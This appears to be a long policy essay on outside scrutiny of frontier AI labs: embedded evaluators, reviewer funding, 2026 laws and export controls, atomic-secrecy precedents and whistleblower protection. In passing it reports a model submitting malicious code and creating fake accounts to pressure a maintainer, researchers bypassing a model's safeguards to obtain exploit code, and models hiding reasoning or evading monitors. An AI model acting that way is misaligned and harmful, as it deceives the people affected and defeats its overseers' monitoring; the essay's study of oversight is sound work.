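Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers are missing. Reviewers who can only request records have to know or guess that those records exist.

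Mowshowitz calls the four groups good choices and is glad the work is happening, but he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He couldn't understand why, since Altman had already publicly promised far more.

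Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can approve each member of some teams and can set different terms for each group. The second objection deserves more attention, because if four groups each negotiate alone, none of them can easily refuse a bad clause that another may accept. A common standard would help. METR suggested one in October, writing that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

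OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promises evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That description is fair because it says "some", but it offers less than Altman promised.

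The critics are right about the promise, but the agreements clearly improve on what outsiders had before. The Hugging Face investigation gave three people six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will have about 480 if they work full time for the four months. They will also be able to study how training shaped a model, which METR's team could not do in August. OpenAI has extended the time and depth of access much more than reviewers' freedom to look around, and without it they are unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

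Researchers outside these few groups get little direct access. An academic with a new idea about why models deceive can't apply to join the Apollo team for a month, and will have to work from two redacted reports. The reports may be very useful, since they should contain evidence about frontier training that academics couldn't gather themselves. But the evaluators will choose questions that OpenAI has agreed to, and nobody else will be able to rerun their tests on the unreleased models.

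### Who pays the reviewers

Few people do this work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent verification of AI, told Huo that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, probably the best known of them, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The companies it examines have raised tens of billions of dollars.

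Commercial testers are growing too. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which measures how well models do the work of particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Its work is less relevant to alignment, but the funding suggests that investors expect testing to become a business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks reviewers need a workable business model, but he sees a danger in having AI companies as the customers. An auditor might worry that it would lose future work if it wrote an unfavourable report.

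Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it wants to work with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. It also shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told Huo that people with enough expertise will nearly always have had some contact with the companies during their careers.

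This problem would be worse under a single international project that employed most of the experts. With several companies, a reviewer who falls out with one can work with another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, nevertheless says that the companies "have all the bargaining power" today. Having several companies to work with would normally give reviewers some leverage, but the companies can all refuse outside review.

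### What the law requires

Kokotajlo wants laws to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. Around the time of the September pledges, Huo reported that no such laws existed. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to external evaluation, with the exceptions already described, but CIO Dive notes that signing it is voluntary. OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025.

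California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires companies to describe their own safety practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the act by explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks such as loss of control. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to this written promise, but they need access to check whether the company keeps it. If Mowshowitz is right, none of OpenAI's four new reviewers has the job of checking.

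In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more laws. One creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private groups that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other sets up a public register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the laws. Fathom had proposed such organisations in 2025. Under its proposal the government would license them, because Freedman fears that without public oversight they would depend on AI companies for revenue and start approving everything. Licensing should make auditors more trustworthy, but it doesn't require companies to give them access.

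Illinois may go further. CIO Dive reported that by May 2026 its legislature had passed an AI bill, which was waiting for the governor's signature. If Illinois requires companies to accept outside audits, it would be an exception to Huo's statement. In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would bring in verification organisations nationally. OpenAI says it would prefer a federal requirement to a collection of state ones.

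For now, the main national commitment is the White House accord of 29 September, a single page signed by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It also does not specify who pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whom it reports to. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, whose terms allow it to do so however narrow those agreements are.

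A court can still force a company to hand over its records. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has not yet responded in court, and the figure may turn out to be wrong. But if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to release documents it would never have shown to a reviewer it had invited. The lawyers would receive these documents after the harm had happened, and perhaps under seal.

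## Whether state or treaty control shuts outsiders out

A court can force a laboratory to open its records, but a government can also force it to close its doors. The argument that a single project would be more closed than today's companies has four steps:

1. Governments treat frontier models as security assets.
2. A single project would hold all of these models.
3. States protect security assets with clearances and criminal law.
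4. Outsiders would therefore see less than they do now.

The history of atomic energy supports the claim about clearances and criminal law. The conclusion is less well supported, because it assumes that private companies can keep letting in whomever they like, and the US government interfered with that freedom more than once in 2026.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They would also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Companies could volunteer to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that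 the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models.

Ten days later the government used export controls instead. Anthropic had just released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both versions, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier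 model.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then found that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

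The controls ended on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that a few days earlier the government had let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for foreign partners. The White House also wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

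The US government treats frontier models as security assets, though it has mostly worried about their hacking skills. It allowed public access to Fable 5 to resume after less than three weeks, even though Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos. Outside researchers could query Fable again, but when its filters block a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user gets a notice, but a reviewer interested in cybersecurity still can't see how Fable would have responded.

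For alignment research, the ban on foreign staff is more worrying than the ban on foreign customers. Under such an order, a foreign researcher could no longer study her own employer's model, and a team of embedded evaluators would lose its foreign members. An international project would employ people from every member country, so a similar order from the host government could stop much of its work. To prevent this, the treaty would have to exempt the project from the host's export law.

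### What the UK institute lost in September

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models before release since 2023 under voluntary agreements with the companies. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had not taken part in Anthropic's pre-release tests.

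Later that month the problem seemed to spread. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

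Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request with three models that the companies had released on 22 September. The evidence about what the institute actually lost is uneven:

| Model | The UK institute's access |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Tested its safeguards in the weeks before its June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before its public release in September |
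| Mythos 5.1 | Had no access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly had to wait for US tests; ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Was testing it by 12 October |

Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only clear case of outsiders being shut out. The institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the White House request. That is likely, since Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, but the company did not tell the institute why. The American official's account of the policy may also be true. The institute tested Astra that same month, but US officials could have finished with it first.

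There is a reasonable case for letting a government repair its own systems before foreigners study a model that can break into them. But an outside tester can influence a release only if it gets the model beforehand. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the company then releases the model at once, a tester who must wait for that review to end has no time with the model before release.

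The White House soon withdrew its request, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

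The institute's access soon proved valuable. During its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (23 October 2026) examined why the model had done this. Anthropic analysed the failure separately, so readers can compare the two accounts. The incident also embarrassed the institute, because its test environment had let the model reach people outside.

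Losing the British testers was more serious because their American counterparts were not publishing. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause public reports on its reviews. It could still test models and share its findings with other agencies. Later that month Anthropic announced that researchers from the unit considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". They may have been right, but the public heard their opinion from the company whose model they had tested.

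### One door or several

The September episode counts against having many laboratories. Hadshar and Davidson expect that officials would struggle to silence several companies with different owners. Yet one White House office approached two rivals at once, and Anthropic appears to have complied. The office didn't need a licensing law. Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the government had already taken its best product off the market.

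Still, having several companies helped. The institute could test OpenAI's Astra while it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In June, Anthropic published its objections to the export order on the day it received it. A state-owned project would be much less likely to object publicly to its owner's decisions, so outsiders might never hear of a similar order.

Having more laboratories makes it less likely that private refusals will shut reviewers out everywhere, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a government order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a government makes every laboratory shut out reviewers, and that if it doesn't, each laboratory has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing them anyway. With one laboratory, the chance that reviewers can't get in anywhere is 44 per cent. With five, it is only slightly above 20 per cent, because all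 five would rarely refuse at once.

A treaty could reduce that second danger. In 2026 Britain had no right to test American models, only voluntary agreements that a request from Washington could override. If Britain joined an international project, the treaty could give it the right to send testers in, and the host would have to break the treaty publicly to keep them out. This is the best reason to think an international project might be more open than national control of private companies. That openness would depend on members writing the right into the treaty, and on the host respecting it even when its own officials are frightened.

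The United States did not keep such a promise to Britain after the Second World War. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and in September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. They kept the agreement secret, even from most of Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most American atomic information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained broad nuclear cooperation only in 1958. A public treaty approved by the host country's legislature would be harder to ignore, though a later legislature could still break it.

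### What atomic secrecy did to science

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. This rule, which MAGIC would copy, is called compartmentalisation. It limits what any one spy or careless talker can give away. It also keeps people from noticing dangers in work they don't know about.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described an example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge was enriching uranium for the bomb. The people handling it knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, because water slows the neutrons down. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw them moving uranium in solution and realised that they might cause an accident. Los Alamos worked out safe quantities and sent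 Feynman to explain. He had to persuade the officers in charge to let him tell the plant's staff about neutrons, and the engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

This is one man's recollection, told for laughs about thirty years later, but it is easy to imagine a similar problem at an AI project. The team that runs the monitors might not know that another team has trained the model on documents describing those monitors. Both teams could follow their instructions perfectly and still leave the model able to evade the monitors. An outside reviewer with access to both teams could spot the problem, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge.

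Even a secret project can choose whether to compartmentalize its work. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists could discuss the whole problem, and Groves put up with it. This openness helped the laboratory, but it also helped the Soviet Union, which received detailed information about the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had arrived with the British mission.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended secrecy beyond government staff. It classed as "restricted data" all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could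 face the death penalty.

The US government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule against a journalist in 1979. Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified material, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional. A similar rule for AI could apply to a graduate student who discovered a better training method on a university's computers, giving her a legal reason not to publish it even if it also made models safer.

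Universities kept some access to nuclear science despite atomic secrecy. From 1946 the US government supplied laboratories with radioactive isotopes for research. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, several countries released large amounts of information about reactors. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified most of their research on controlled fusion.

The opening of fusion research made an outside check possible. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a device called a tokamak, and many Western scientists doubted the result. The Soviet team invited British physicists to Moscow with their own laser equipment. In 1969 the visitors confirmed the result, which led laboratories elsewhere to build tokamaks. The check convinced people because the visitors had no stake in the Soviet design and measured the temperature in a different way.

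State ownership therefore allows a lot of outside science once officials decide that a subject is mainly civilian. Alignment would be a harder case because the models that researchers need may also be able to design attacks, whereas fusion researchers could work without weapons data. A government that owned every such model would probably release findings about older ones first, so outsiders would be checking the alignment of systems that the project had already replaced.

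### Inspectors who can't publish

Inspecting private laboratories does not guarantee openness either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI inspection, forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn on duty. Under its standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons, it may pass specific findings to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them. It can publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

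Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes a general statement about whether countries have kept their nuclear material in peaceful use. Member governments get a longer report with restricted circulation. Outside experts on Iran have often relied on leaked copies of the agency's reports. Countries can also object to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. The agency protested but acknowledged that its agreement with Iran formally allowed this.

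Without these secrecy rules, fewer countries would let foreigners walk through a plant, and inspectors might spread the knowledge they are supposed to contain. The Board can still refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, so secrecy doesn't make the inspectors powerless. But without an agreed test for alignment, outside scientists could not tell whether an inspector had judged the evidence well.

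American oversight of AI companies is already fairly secret. Besides the classified tests and the pause in public reports, the White House has drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and AI Now Institute reports that only the participating companies know its details. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for their research, but it did not extend these promises to outside alignment researchers.

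A single international project would probably be more closed to outsiders than inspected companies, because academics can at least query the models that companies sell. The project's treaty could require similar public access to its models, but its managers could suspend that access without losing their income.

### Outsiders with clearances

One way to get outside scrutiny of secret work is to give outsiders clearances. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists, has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960. Its members choose their own successors, do most of their studies in the summer, and then return to their universities. They have access to secret information that ordinary academics lack, but their careers don't depend on a weapons laboratory.

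In 2006 JASON reviewed Los Alamos and Livermore's estimate of how long the plutonium cores in American warheads would last. It agreed that most types would last at least a century, much longer than officials had assumed, and the government released a short summary. The finding weakened one argument for the replacement warhead that Congress later refused to fund. A similar group could spend a summer inside an AI project examining the weights and training records, then publish an unclassified judgement.

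JASON's independence has limits. The agencies that pay for its studies choose most of the questions and decide how much the public may read. In 2019 the Pentagon let its long-standing contract with the group lapse, and the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to keep the group going. A treaty for an AI project could guarantee a similar review group's budget and let the group choose some of its own questions. Requiring security clearance would still keep out many capable people, and members couldn't test new ideas on colleagues who lacked clearance.

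Each member state could also nominate its own reviewers. If nine countries sent two each, the project would have 18 reviewers whose salaries it did not pay and whose careers it did not control. They could come from different research traditions, which would help if the project's own staff shared a blind spot. The project should have only a narrow right to reject them. Otherwise, it could remove the most experienced reviewers, as Iran did.

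The obvious objection to admitting outside scientists is that one may be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos. The Americans had relied on British vetting, and the British had missed his communist sympathies or not taken them seriously enough. Reviewers could work on the project's machines and leave without copies of the weights, but a good scientist can remember a training method. Joint vetting would reduce the risk, but it would also give the host an easy way to exclude a critic.

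Governments may also keep their reviewers quiet. Business Standard reported that when Britain faced losing access in September, its officials played down the likely impact and stressed how closely they worked with Washington. That may have been wise, since Britain regained access within weeks. But a government that needs a favour from the host has a reason not to publish an embarrassing finding. Nominated reviewers would be more useful to the public if they could publish their conclusions without permission from their own government or the project.

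In an October 2026 letter, scientists asked for both isolation and independent oversight. These are compatible if isolation applies to the machines and not to the reviewers' conclusions. A reviewer could run tests on MAGIC's isolated computers and leave with a written judgement, if MAGIC's non-disclosure agreements allowed it. Some findings would have to stay secret, such as a reliable way to disable a model's safeguards, but many would not. For example, telling the public that Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer does not help anyone obtain the model.

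## Whistleblowers in companies and in international organisations

Staff often know about a problem before any reviewer does. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model has been hiding its reasoning from the monitors, and her manager tells her not to write it down. She has to work out whom she can tell, whether the law would protect her, which court would hear her claim if she lost her job, and where she could work afterwards. The answers depend a lot on whether she works for a company or an international organisation.

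### Reporting a company

In 2024 the law offered whistleblowers at AI companies little help. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

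California has since closed part of this gap with *SB 53*, which became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

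The same employees can report a company that breaks the act, for example by not following its own published safety framework. The engineer could take either kind of concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send her monthly updates. If the company fired her, she could sue and ask a state superior court for a temporary order during the case. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with making companies tell staff their rights.

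But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If the engineer built data pipelines and came across the problem by chance, she would have to rely on an older California law that protects people who report legal violations. The list of people she may tell also leaves out outside reviewers and journalists. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will get only an anonymised annual summary. So the law may help an official learn about a dangerous model, but it does little to inform alignment researchers elsewhere.

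European law is broader in some ways. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes anonymous reports from anyone with a professional connection to a developer, and they can answer follow-up questions without giving their name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials should explain what they have done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Act's *Article 87*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the act. eucrim said this protection against retaliation would start on 2 August 2026.

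The directive also protects people who go to the press if officials don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger. National courts hear retaliation claims, and the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for its actions. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the protection covers people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could use the anonymous inbox, but would probably have to rely on the Commission to keep her name secret.

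The United States still has no federal law of this kind. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would protect reports of security weaknesses and of a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Grassley tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

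Congress could also weaken California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, was later reworking it to override only weaker state laws. It isn't clear how either version would affect SB 53's protections for staff.

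Even with good laws, it is hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. An employee who loses her job in California can at least look for work at a rival, because the state's courts rarely enforce non-compete clauses.

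### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had worked on a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep the chain of thought readable so that people can monitor it. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

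The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the draft.

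On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

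The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

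Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its research leaders as saying that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company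 also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had been complaining to its leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT launched, and that some had concluded management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security.

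Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company hasn't described what the three did. It says it keeps employment matters private, which is normal. It could still have given the researchers written reasons, but they say it did not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong. thezvi observes that this explanation made OpenAI look worse, so the company may have learned to say less.

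SB 53 would help the researchers only in part, even if their account is accurate. It does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt. It might protect what Balesni told the senior executive, if he reasonably believed the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger. If he then showed that telling the executive had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information. A court could examine the evidence the public has not seen, but no court is known to have done so.

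The dismissals may deter other people, whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic set such a rule when it agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access. It told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A similar rule at OpenAI would have protected the researchers if they had followed it, and would have made OpenAI's case for dismissing them much easier to judge if they had not.

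The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. It did not, and METR was among the four groups that signed agreements in November. All three researchers still objected to the terms, including the limits on talking to staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

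On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, their letter says two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is right, the two employees used the internal route that whistleblower laws encourage, and it didn't work.

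### Reporting an international organisation

If the engineer worked for an international organisation, she probably couldn't sue it in an ordinary court. States usually grant these organisations immunity so that a host country can't control them through its courts. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, but also requires it to provide some other way to settle private disputes.

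Staff of international organisations bring employment disputes to tribunals. Since 2009, UN employees have taken their cases to a Dispute Tribunal, and they can appeal to an Appeals Tribunal. Many other bodies, including CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. These tribunals have independent judges, but someone who suspects retaliation may find them frustrating. The ILO's tribunal decides nearly every case on paper, so an employee rarely gets to question the manager who dismissed her. When the UN's tribunal cancels a dismissal, the UN can normally pay compensation instead of taking the person back.

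The tribunals can rule against powerful governments. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries for banned weapons. In 2003, when his successor had been in office for a year, the ILO's tribunal ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, including his pay for the rest of his term.

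In Europe, a dismissed employee may also be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Outside companies had supplied two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, to the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany. When their work there ended, they claimed in the German courts that they had become the agency's employees. The courts refused to hear the claim because the agency had immunity, so the two men complained to the European Court that Germany had denied them access to a court.

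Waite and Kennedy lost, but the judges' test in *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999) is still important. A state may recognise an organisation's immunity if the restriction on access to a court is proportionate. An important factor is whether the person has "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The judges thought Waite and Kennedy had such means, because the agency had an independent appeals board and the two men might also have sued the companies that supplied them to the agency.

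National courts have sometimes used this test to set immunity aside. In 2009 Belgium's highest civil court let a former employee of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, rely on a national court because the organisation's appeals commission was not independent enough. But in a later case about UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica, the European Court of Human Rights said that immunity can be acceptable even when claimants have no other way to seek a remedy. The court's judgments don't bind the United States, where an appeals court in 2010 dismissed a UN employee's claims of sexual harassment and retaliation because the UN was immune. The legal protection available to an AI project's staff would therefore depend partly on its location.

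| | Company in California | Company under EU law | International organisation with UN-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can safely tell | Managers, internal investigators, state and federal authorities | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the press | Internal investigators and, in narrow cases, outsiders |
| Who hears a retaliation claim | State court | National court | The organisation's tribunal |
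| Where else she can work | Rival laboratories | Rival laboratories, depending on her contract | No other frontier laboratory, if the project has a monopoly |

Unlike SB 53, UN rules protect some disclosures to outsiders. A staff member may go outside if, for example, this is necessary to prevent a significant threat to public health and safety, and if the internal route has failed or would expose her to retaliation. An AI project that adopted these rules would offer better formal protection than California does, but the rules did little in practice to protect James Wasserstrom.

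### Wasserstrom and the OPCW inspectors

Wasserstrom, an American, ran the UN office that oversaw public companies in Kosovo, which the UN then administered. In 2007 he told UN investigators about a suspected scheme to pay kickbacks to UN and Kosovo officials over a planned power plant. The UN mission closed his office. UN police stopped him at the border and searched his home, and the mission put up posters to keep him out of its buildings.

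The mission said it was investigating him for a possible conflict of interest over consultancy work. The UN's investigators concluded that he had not suffered retaliation. The Ethics Office, which is supposed to protect UN whistleblowers, accepted this conclusion.

In 2012 the Dispute Tribunal decided that the Ethics Office had failed to examine his case properly. It later awarded him $65,000, including $15,000 in costs, although he had asked for more than $3 million. In 2014 a majority of the Appeals Tribunal overturned the decision, reasoning that the Ethics Office could only make recommendations, so its conclusion was not a decision a tribunal could review. Seven years after his report, the judges had not settled whether anyone had retaliated against him.

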